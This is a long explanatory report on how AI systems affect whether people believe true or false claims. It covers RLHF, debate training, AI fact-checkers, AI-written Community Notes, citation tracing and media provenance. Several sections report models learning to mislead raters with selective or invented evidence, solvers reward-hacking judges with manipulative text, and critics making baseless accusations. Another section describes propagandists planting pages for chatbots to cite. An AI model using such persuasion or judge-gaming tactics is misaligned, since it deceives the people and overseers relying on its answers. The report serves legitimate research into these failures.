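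The models arguing in these experiments weren't trained to persuade the judges. Many AI companies, however, train their models to win approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the company trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This training reinforces whatever raters approve of, including errors they tend to miss.

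In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people checked answers from models before and after RLHF. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long text and ten minutes to check a program. In training, models were rewarded for programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| What the training rewarded | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
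|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratings of arguments about texts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Predicted ratings of general chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passing two simple tests of a program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 points more often overall, but the answers were hardly more correct. The trained models defended wrong answers more consistently, with selective or invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read.

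Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the result. They found that the model that predicted ratings never saw the text, and that the model in training saw too little of it to work out the answer in most cases. When they corrected one of the three setups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy to more than 70%. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment. Wen's team replied that they withheld the text to imitate raters who have no time to read it.

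Both sets of results fit the idea that true answers do best when someone can check them. If a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognize it, the model can win more approval only by becoming more convincing. When the model and judge both have the text, being right becomes a good way to win approval.

### Training models to win debates

Giving a model an opponent might keep training from rewarding persuasion alone. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained to imitate human judges. It was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging the fully trained debaters than when judging ones that had only learned to imitate earlier transcripts.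 Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, the same way made it more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before training, while the trained consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with another model as judge. This was much less true of consultants, which suggests they had learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

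Replies contributed little here too. Averaged over different stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, 75% of cases where it read two consultants' separate arguments side by side, and 68% of cases with a single consultant. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing evidence for both answers, and perhaps from training in which unsupported claims competed with supported ones.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment that used math problems and hid nothing from the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

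One model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both the solver and the critic. A smaller model that stayed the same, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge. It read the solution and a short critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them.

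| What earned the solver its reward | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's approval, with no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| The judge's approval after a critique | 74.7% | Stayed near its best |
| Matching the known answer | 77.3% | Leveled off |

The gain of about 2 points closes 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval alone and training on the right answers. The difference is small and based on only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the right answers. The more useful finding is that accuracy didn't collapse afterward. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that has to be stopped at the right moment is risky.

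The researchers measured the judge's reliability as the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily while the judge's approval kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained text aimed at influencing the judge instead of solving the problem. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

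Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. The judge's reliability now declined fastest with no critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the solver could also reply to the critic. When it could reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. So Elasky's finding that later rounds add nothing may not hold during training, at least when the judge can't check much for itself.

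### Better answers, but not honest critics

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded anything, because it was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solver was wrong. It pointed out some real gaps in the reasoning but also made many trivial complaints, and with the weakened judge it often made false accusations. Debate training rewarded the solver for correct answers but did not reward the critic for honesty. Because one model played both roles, the developer would also have a model practiced at making misleading objections. Sneaky provers in prover-verifier games pose a similar problem.

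In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every exchange. The researchers fixed this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. They think that without such constraints, debate training will probably end with the critic exploiting the judge.

Something like this happened in an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also used math problems and a weaker judge. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could solve most of these problems before training, and think this is why Wells's team limited how much the model could reason.

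Answers can improve while the judge gets worse, probably because training depends on whether correct solutions get more reward than wrong ones, not on how many verdicts are right. Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 75% of the time. After the critic becomes more aggressive, the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are right about half the time. But the gap between the two acceptance rates has only shrunk from 30 points to 25, so training still favors correct solutions nearly as much.

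Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. The group then favored whatever a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, choosing the judge's favorite solutions lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Favoring the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. Replies to the critic helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs written in Lean.

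In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Selecting from 50 drafts can only find tactics the solver already uses occasionally, whereas long training can develop new ones that a fixed critic may fail to detect. That would explain the disagreement, but Arcadia Alignment tested too few problems to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

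### How much of the advantage survives

Testing a judge before training does little to predict how quickly the judge will become unreliable. In Kenton's 2026 experiment, training on the judge's approval alone worked at first and reached nearly the same peak accuracy as debate. The difference became clear only after the solver had spent a long time learning what the judge would accept.

The audit based on Elasky's work has a similar weakness. It tests whether the critic's verdicts are better than the judge's, but a critic rewarded for winning will eventually object to almost everything. Its verdict then carries no information, and a judge that follows it will reject correct and wrong solutions alike. The specific errors the critic points out can still help, but only if the judge checks them. A developer would therefore need to repeat the audit during training and give more weight to whether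 the judge checks claims.

Two further results suggest that training may favor persuasion even when a model is able to tell the truth. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. In runs with a fifth of the problems, the ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's blind spots are much the same from one problem to the next, while each problem may need different mathematics.

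On math, debate kept its advantage throughout the training the researchers ran, provided they limited the critic. The judge could also redo some of the work, since it solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. Kenton's team expects judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective questions, where there may be no calculation to redo.

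## Does AI fact-checking correct false beliefs without weakening true ones?

Judges in the math experiments could often redo part of the calculation, but someone who sees a startling post about a politician usually can't do a similar check. Few people would read a debate about the post. Most are more likely to ask a single AI system whether it is true. Unlike a debater or a consultant, an AI fact-checker has no assigned side to defend. Whether it favors truth depends on how often its verdicts are right and whether people follow the right verdicts more readily than the wrong ones.

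### From a claim to a verdict

A fact-checking system picks out a claim, retrieves evidence, gives a verdict and explains it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) includes the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. A checker has to separate the two parts, find a page about Voyager 2's 1989 visit and a count of the moons, compare them with the claim, and write a short answer.

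*What do people want to fact-check?* examined nearly 2,500 statements that people submitted to an AI fact-checker and found that evidence couldn't settle about one in four. AI fact-checkers also make more errors when a search misses evidence they need. In Si's tests, a search of Wikipedia returned all the necessary sentences for 81.5% of the claims. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on about 80% of those claims and 68% of the rest.

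An AI fact-checker can label a true claim false (a false alarm), which leads people to doubt something they should believe, or label a false claim true (a miss), which gives a falsehood the checker's endorsement. Many checkers can also return a verdict of "unsure," which people may read as a sign that the claim is true or that it is false.

### A good record on falsehoods was not enough

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw fact-checks by people, a third also saw fact-checks by GPT-3.5, and a fourth could choose whether to open GPT-3.5's fact-checks. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

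GPT-3.5 called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

GPT-3.5's fact-checks didn't improve discernment, the gap between people's belief in true and false headlines. The gap was 4.5 points smaller among people who had to read the fact-checks than among people who saw only headlines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fact-checks by people widened the gap by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines, only three of which GPT-3.5 had confirmed.

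Some of the AI's verdicts made people's beliefs less accurate. When it called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by about 13 percentage points. When it said it was unsure about a false headline, the share who believed it rose by 9 points, perhaps because people took "unsure" to mean "quite possibly true". The first result rests on four headlines and the second on only two, so the effects may differ in size for other headlines.

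People who chose to open the fact-checks were also more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that GPT-3.5 had correctly labeled false. They may have opened the fact-checks for headlines they already found plausible, so this doesn't show that the fact-checks misled them.

Newer models are much better at recognizing true headlines. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, studied 705 Americans using two chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with web search. The researchers told one to reflect left-leaning views and the other right-leaning views, and limited each to news outlets with the same leaning. The chatbots correctly labeled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones. Participants used both chatbots in the first study and picked one in the second. The table shows how much participants' trust in a headline changed on a five-point scale.

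| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, it reduced people's trust in the headline about as much as a correct verdict increased it. People were more resistant when a chatbot called a false headline true. True beliefs therefore had little protection except the chatbot's accuracy, which was high enough that trust moved in the right direction overall.

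The test was easy for the chatbots, though, because all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the researchers had told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible. In many cases, a chatbot only had to find a verdict that a person had already written. Nobody rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from rating them a second time.

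### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

An explanation might let people catch a checker's mistakes. Si and colleagues tested this with 80 people and 200 claims, half of them true, written to fool readers. People working alone judged 59% of the claims correctly. They got 73% right with ten passages from Wikipedia and 74% with GPT-3.5's explanation. The explanation also cut the time per claim from about two and a half minutes to one.

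The average hides a large difference between good and bad explanations.

| What people saw | Right when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Right when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had guessed. Those who caught an error had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself, such as by calling a claim false and then describing facts that supported it. Better models probably produce fewer of these contradictions, which would remove one of the few clues people used.

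In the last condition, GPT-3.5 argued both for and against each claim, like a debate with one turn per side. This protected people from wrong verdicts but reduced the benefit of right ones, because GPT-3.5 could invent evidence for the wrong side. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. He was fifth, but GPT-3.5's argument for the claim repeated that he was third.

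Compared with a single explanation, showing both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when the verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the verdict was right. At those rates, showing both sides is better only if the checker is wrong more than 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of these claims. For a checker that is right 90% of the time, always adding an opposing case would probably do more harm than good, unless that case has to be limited to evidence people can verify.

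### How accurate are current checkers?

The answer depends heavily on who chooses the questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that many of the six commercial chatbots tested in February 2026 correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news. They did worse in Hindi, and much worse when a question contained a slightly wrong premise. Difficulty with wrong premises is a serious weakness in a fact-checker, since people often ask about claims that are slightly wrong.

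Chatbots score lower on tests built around falsehoods. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models on over 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models had to pick PolitiFact's exact rating from six labels, which is harder than separating true from false. The paper concludes that models need curated context to fact-check political claims reliably, even if they can reason and search the web.

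Curated evidence mostly means the work of human fact-checkers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false stories before and after publishing articles that debunked them. After publication, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used its work to correctly identify images of Earth as AI-generated, but two other Gemini models still got them wrong.

When news is breaking, an AI fact-checker may have no reliable sources to retrieve yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes people turning to Grok during a flood of fake and recycled war footage. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the volume and reach of manipulated content were far greater in the larger war of 2026.

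### "@grok is this true?"

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has answered questions publicly on X since March 2025. A user who doubts a post can tag Grok in a reply. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok or a similar account run by the AI company Perplexity between February and September 2025.

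On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports a newer version of the study with 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok therefore came close to the fact-checkers' level of agreement, but that level is low enough that many of the posts people ask about have no settled verdict to compare Grok with.

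Republicans sent requests to Grok much more often than Democrats did, and Democrats sent requests to Perplexity much more often than Republicans did. Users from both parties more often asked about posts by Republicans, and both systems were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by the two systems improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

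In experiments by He and colleagues, people followed a chatbot with the opposite political slant almost as readily as one that shared their own. But when they could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If each side ends up with its own checker, an error in one will mislead mostly the people on that side, and they won't have the other side's checker to correct it.

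*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that in a sample of 169,137 exchanges, Grok's replies rarely reached anyone except the person who asked.

### Half of the doubted posts were true

People who ask for a fact-check are often doubting something true. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. Grok's verdicts can be wrong, but Perplexity gave the same verdict for 84% of sampled posts that Grok rated true and 80% of those it rated false, excluding claims Perplexity couldn't resolve.

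The share of false claims largely determines how many true ones a checker wrongly flags as false. Suppose a checker flags 5% of true claims. If a share f of 1,000 claims is false, it wrongly flags 1,000 × (1 − f) × 0.05 true claims.

| Share of claims that are false | True claims flagged | False claims flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 450 | 5% |
| 10% | 45 | 90 | 33% |
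| 2% | 49 | 18 | 73% |

The first row is close to the situation on X, where people choose what to ask about. The last row is closer to a system that scans everything people read, such as the "community notes for everything" in Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics*. The same checker is useful in the first setting, but in the second, nearly three in four of its warnings would be wrong. Designers would need to make false alarms far rarer or check only claims that someone has already questioned.

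If 100 people read each claim and a false alarm reduces belief as much as it did in DeVerna's experiment, the 45 false alarms in the middle row would keep a reader from believing a true claim in about 570 cases.

A checker that also confirms true claims can more than make up for this. In the middle row, it could confirm as many as 855 true claims, and in the experiments with GPT-5.1 a correct confirmation raised trust about as much as a false alarm lowered it. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of verdicts in a database of 39 organizations were "true". Readers who see only warnings may doubt true claims as well, as Hoes and colleagues found with fact-checks.

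### Notes that both sides find helpful

In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections with sources, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. To decide which notes appear, X uses a "bridging" algorithm that favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide.

The algorithm estimates each rating as a sum:

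rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm learns raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about politics, but these viewpoints closely match the left–right divide. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right finds the first note helpful, while 70% of each side finds the second helpful. By overall approval, the first note leads 80% to 70%. The algorithm attributes the split over the first note to its slant and estimates that only about half of raters with no leaning would find it helpful, so the second note ranks higher.

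There is good reason to expect this to favor truth, because a person who would rather reject a note but still rates it helpful has probably seen something convincing in it, most likely a source that anyone can open. Each side checks the other, like the rivals in Milgrom and Roberts's model.

However, the Community Notes algorithm measures agreement, not truth. Both sides can approve a false note if they share a mistake, and a party's supporters may keep a true note from appearing if it embarrasses their party. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system and that notes tend to cover topics that are easier to check.

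The notes that appear seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines, where a 2024 study found that 97% of a sample were entirely accurate. Medicine has unusually good sources, though. Research cited by *Needs More Ratings* (2026) also found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display one, and that notes usually appear after about 80% of a post's engagement is over.

Grok is much faster than Community Notes and covers more posts. In Wack and Warren's sample, its typical answer came within a minute, while only 3.3% of the posts ever displayed a note, usually hours later. Notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true. About one note in five was on a post that Grok rated true. Of these notes, 37% dealt with framing, missing context or side details without disputing the main claim, so not all of them were mistakes. That 37%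 may have been correcting paltering (using true statements to mislead), which a verdict of "true" would miss.

X's rules also prevent Community Notes from confirming posts. X displayed none of the 2,981 notes that contributors wrote in support of posts in the sample, although raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading.

### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program, describe its limits on these AI writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer has to pass automatic tests on 50 notes, which check that links work and screen for abuse and opinionated language. After that, its daily limit depends on how people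 rate its notes. A writer whose notes succeed often enough can write up to 500 a day.

AI writers quickly took over much of the note-writing. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* put their share of helpful notes at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. By June 2026, X's own AI writer alone wrote 52% of the notes that appeared. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no proposal from a person, so AI is covering many posts that volunteers had left alone.

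*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the best comparison with human notes. It compares 1,614 notes that the study's AI writer published over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, center and right all rated the AI notes helpful more often. But X ended up displaying only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes, probably because it made posts available to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. The AI notes therefore tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings.

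Raters could also say what was wrong with a note. Among ratings that were less than fully favorable, they marked AI notes as incorrect 24.0% of the time and human notes 22.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. They called AI notes unnecessary much more often, 36.6% of the time versus 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer had often taken a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it. AI notes cited somewhat more reliable sources on average than human notes did, but a note can still misdescribe a reliable source.

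In February 2026, X added notes that Grok drafts and people help revise. De and colleagues found that suggestions from people made these notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed the finished notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, partly because too few people rated them.

All these results measure raters' opinions of the notes, not experts' judgments of their accuracy. This difference matters more as developers train AI writers on the ratings. X trained one of its models on notes that people had found helpful, uses another to predict which drafts will succeed, and withdraws notes that get bad early ratings. This optimizes the writers for approval, and in some experiments models trained for approval became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Requiring approval from both political sides makes slanted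 notes less likely to succeed, but it gives little protection against errors that neither side can spot. X could find out whether such errors are becoming more common by having experts regularly check a random sample of displayed notes, as researchers did with the vaccine notes.

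## Does tracing claims to their sources expose falsehoods?

A Community Note usually links to a source that anyone can open. A source-tracing tool would do something similar for every claim a person reads, showing where the claim came from instead of judging whether it is true.

### Following a number back

In Forethought's December 2025 design sketch, the tool first splits a text into single claims and marks each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. For each borrowed claim, it follows the citations, and the citations in those sources, to build a tree. Where a writer cites nothing, it estimates the most likely origin. It scores each link by the quality of the source, allows for conflicts of interest, and looks for sources that cite each other in a circle.

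Suppose a news article says that 70% of office workers forget their training within a week. The article cites a consulting firm's report, which cites a training company's blog post. The post cites a business book, and the book cites the consulting firm's website, which links back to the report. None of these sources describes a survey, but someone who saw the figure in all of them might count each as a confirmation. A tool that traces the citations would show that these sources give no reason to believe the figure. It wouldn't show that the figure is false, since somebody may have done a survey that none of them cites.

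A sourcing error may have been made several steps before the claim being checked. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines AI agents that work together to research and write reports. One agent's notes gave figures for how much public pension investors put into infrastructure and credited them to an OECD survey. Another agent repeated the notes faithfully. Only checking the notes against the survey revealed that it didn't support the figures. The first agent could have found them in other documents it had been given. Tracing a claim can therefore reveal a sourcing error whether the claim is true or false.

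Longer chains also give the tool more chances to make mistakes, as Forethought warns. If it judges each link correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six links in a chain right only 74% of the time.

### Why inventions should be harder to trace

True claims usually start with something that left a record, such as a survey, a court case or a measurement, which an honest writer can easily cite. Someone who invents a statistic must either cite nothing, cite a real source that doesn't support it, or fabricate one.

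Made-up references are the easiest to catch, because a program can look up each one without understanding the argument. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid citations in 1.08% of papers at AI conferences, and AI systems probably invented some of those citations.

Milgrom's argument about silence applies here too. If readers know that true claims normally have a source, they can count a missing source against a claim. Suppose, hypothetically, that the tool finds a sound source for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A claim that seemed equally likely to be true or false is then 89% likely to be true if the tool finds a sound source, and 18% likely if it doesn't. The real advantage depends on how well citations match the claims they accompany.

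### Citations that don't support the answer

Claims in AI-written answers often match their sources poorly. In mid-2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. The European Broadcasting Union's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, the rate is 15% for Copilot and Perplexity, 24% for ChatGPT and 72% for Gemini. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

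The models in that study are now old, and in the BBC's part of it every assistant except Gemini had improved over six months. But a newer audit also found many unsupported statements. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. About a fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

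These questions were longer and harder than most searches. Agnoli and colleagues cite an audit of simpler, non-medical questions in which only 11% of claims lacked support.

The overviews' accuracy was unrelated to whether their citations supported them, which is the study's most awkward finding for source tracing. Overviews whose citations held up scored no better against standards written by doctors, and overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. Google's model may write from what it learned in training and then look for pages that seem to fit, in which case the links don't show where the answer came from. Forethought suggests giving little trust to AI answers that provide no sources, which would encourage developers to make their systems easier to audit. On these health questions, though, readers following that rule would have distrusted answers that were about as accurate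 as the others.

The tool also has to judge whether a page supports a claim, and AI models can be bad at this. *Citation Failure* (2025) cites research in which their accuracy fell to about 50% in complex cases. For *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers changed the page number in a legal citation to point to a passage about casino competition in Atlantic City. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted the page as the source of a quotation about reading statements in context, although the quoted words weren't there. In other cases it invented reasons why a page supported a claim, or accepted a page because it was on the same topic. An ordinary text search would have caught the missing quotation, so a tracer should use simple programs to check exact words and numbers, and use the language model only for paraphrases.

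### Links that few people open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. The answers came with no links, one link or five. Some participants got relevant links, while others got random ones taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they came with links, even random ones, though relevant links increased trust more. Five links increased trust no more than one did.

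Participants checked the links in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and checking only meant moving the mouse over a link to see its address. When they checked random links, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without links. Checking may have removed the undeserved trust, or the people who checked may have been more skeptical from the start.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment in which 4,927 Americans read AI search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. References made people trust the answers more and be more willing to share them, and invalid or invented references did so as much as valid ones did. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

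A tool that only displays citations is close to symmetric, since it helps a false answer nearly as much as a true one. To favor truth, a tracing tool has to open the links itself and show the result where people will see it without clicking.

### Signed records for images and video

Under an industry standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program can attach "content credentials" to a photograph or video. These are a digitally signed record of the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Credentials are optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots and most uploads remove them, so a missing record isn't evidence of fakery. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the standard guarantees only that tampering with the record and with certain parts of the file can be detected. It doesn't establish that a picture is authentic,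 and a genuine photograph with a valid record can still have a false caption.

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how people react to provenance records. In a mock Twitter feed, 595 people in the United States and Britain saw nine posts, first without records and then with them. For about half of the participants, some of the records were incomplete or invalid. Each time, participants rated their agreement with a claim about the image or video on a five-point scale. Records were especially useful when they showed that an image combined several pictures. In those cases, they lowered agreement with the false claims by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

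| Record shown | Change in belief when the claim was true | Change when it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

An incomplete record made people doubt honest material, although it made them doubt deceptive material more. An invalid record lowered belief in true claims more than twice as much as in false ones. The study used only nine posts, so some of these differences may come from the particular pictures. But Feng and colleagues also compared the same posts with and without warnings of an incomplete or invalid record, and both warnings generally lowered belief.

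Nobody had told the participants what the warnings meant. A record becomes incomplete when someone edits the file in a program that doesn't support the standard, which honest people will often do. It becomes invalid when someone tampers with it, so a propagandist could discredit a real photograph by reposting it with a damaged record.

Labels that say only "AI-Generated" have a similar problem. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people true and false claims illustrated with either AI-generated or human-made images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when they saw labels, up from 82.1% without them. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, discernment (d′) fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a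 barely statistically significant drop. Some participants saw a few wrong labels, as they would on a real platform.

### Sources planted for AI systems to find

A propagandist can publish a false story on many websites, worded to match the questions people are likely to ask chatbots about the news, so that the chatbots' searches find it. The answers cite few pages. According to *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025), OpenAI's answers about the two main US parties contained just under four citations on average, to about three different pages. For the Japanese Communist Party, the averages were 2.1 citations and 1.5 pages. On an obscure subject, a single planted page could supply all the evidence for an answer.

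Chatbots can cite propaganda sites when answering ordinary questions. When Czech Radio asked why Ukraine's president doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a site that Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. That doesn't show that anyone had planted the page for chatbots, or that the page made the answers false.

Estimates of contamination depend heavily on the questions testers ask. Questions about the propagandist's own stories, in his own wording, will reveal far more of it than questions the public usually asks. The cause also matters. Planted pages might crowd out good sources on major subjects, or chatbots might cite them mainly where hardly any other sources exist. The second problem would be narrower, and reliable publishers could reduce it by filling the gaps. Full Fact's test with fake images of Earth suggests that filling the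 gaps works for some models but not others.

Tracing can reveal when many sources are really one. Suppose each of three newsrooms has a 10% chance of believing a false rumor. If they check it independently, all three will report it only once in a thousand times. If they all copy one website that is as likely to believe it as they are, all three will report it one time in ten. A tool that finds the shared origin lets readers see that the three reports are no better evidence than one. A propagandist could respond by inventing a separate witness for each site, which AI makes easy. Every chain would then end at what looks like an original source, so the tool would have to investigate the witnesses.

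Tracing helps against paltering when the original source contains what the writer left out. One of Feng's posts used a real photograph of a meteor, taken from an angle that made it seem to fall into a volcano, and the caption said it had fallen in. The photographer reported hearing no crash, and calculations put the meteor about 10 kilometers away. A signed record would have confirmed only that the photograph was real, but tracing the story back to the photographer provides evidence against the caption.

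In other cases, the source leaves out the same facts as the answer. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy, and didn't mention the two constitutional changes that had worked in his favor. A tracer could show that all three pages came from the Russian government, which would give readers a reason to look elsewhere but wouldn't tell them what was missing.

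### True claims without documents

Tracing works against people whose evidence was never written down. If guards beat a prisoner and then write the official report, a document supports the false account and only the prisoner's word supports the true one. Communities that pass on knowledge by speech have the same disadvantage. The people who knew how to prepare manioc, for example, couldn't say why the steps mattered.

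A lack of sources also affects languages with less material online. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found citations in 86% of answers to Hindi questions, compared with about 94% for the United States and Canada. The Hindi answers were also less accurate, perhaps because the chatbots' searches found too little relevant material.

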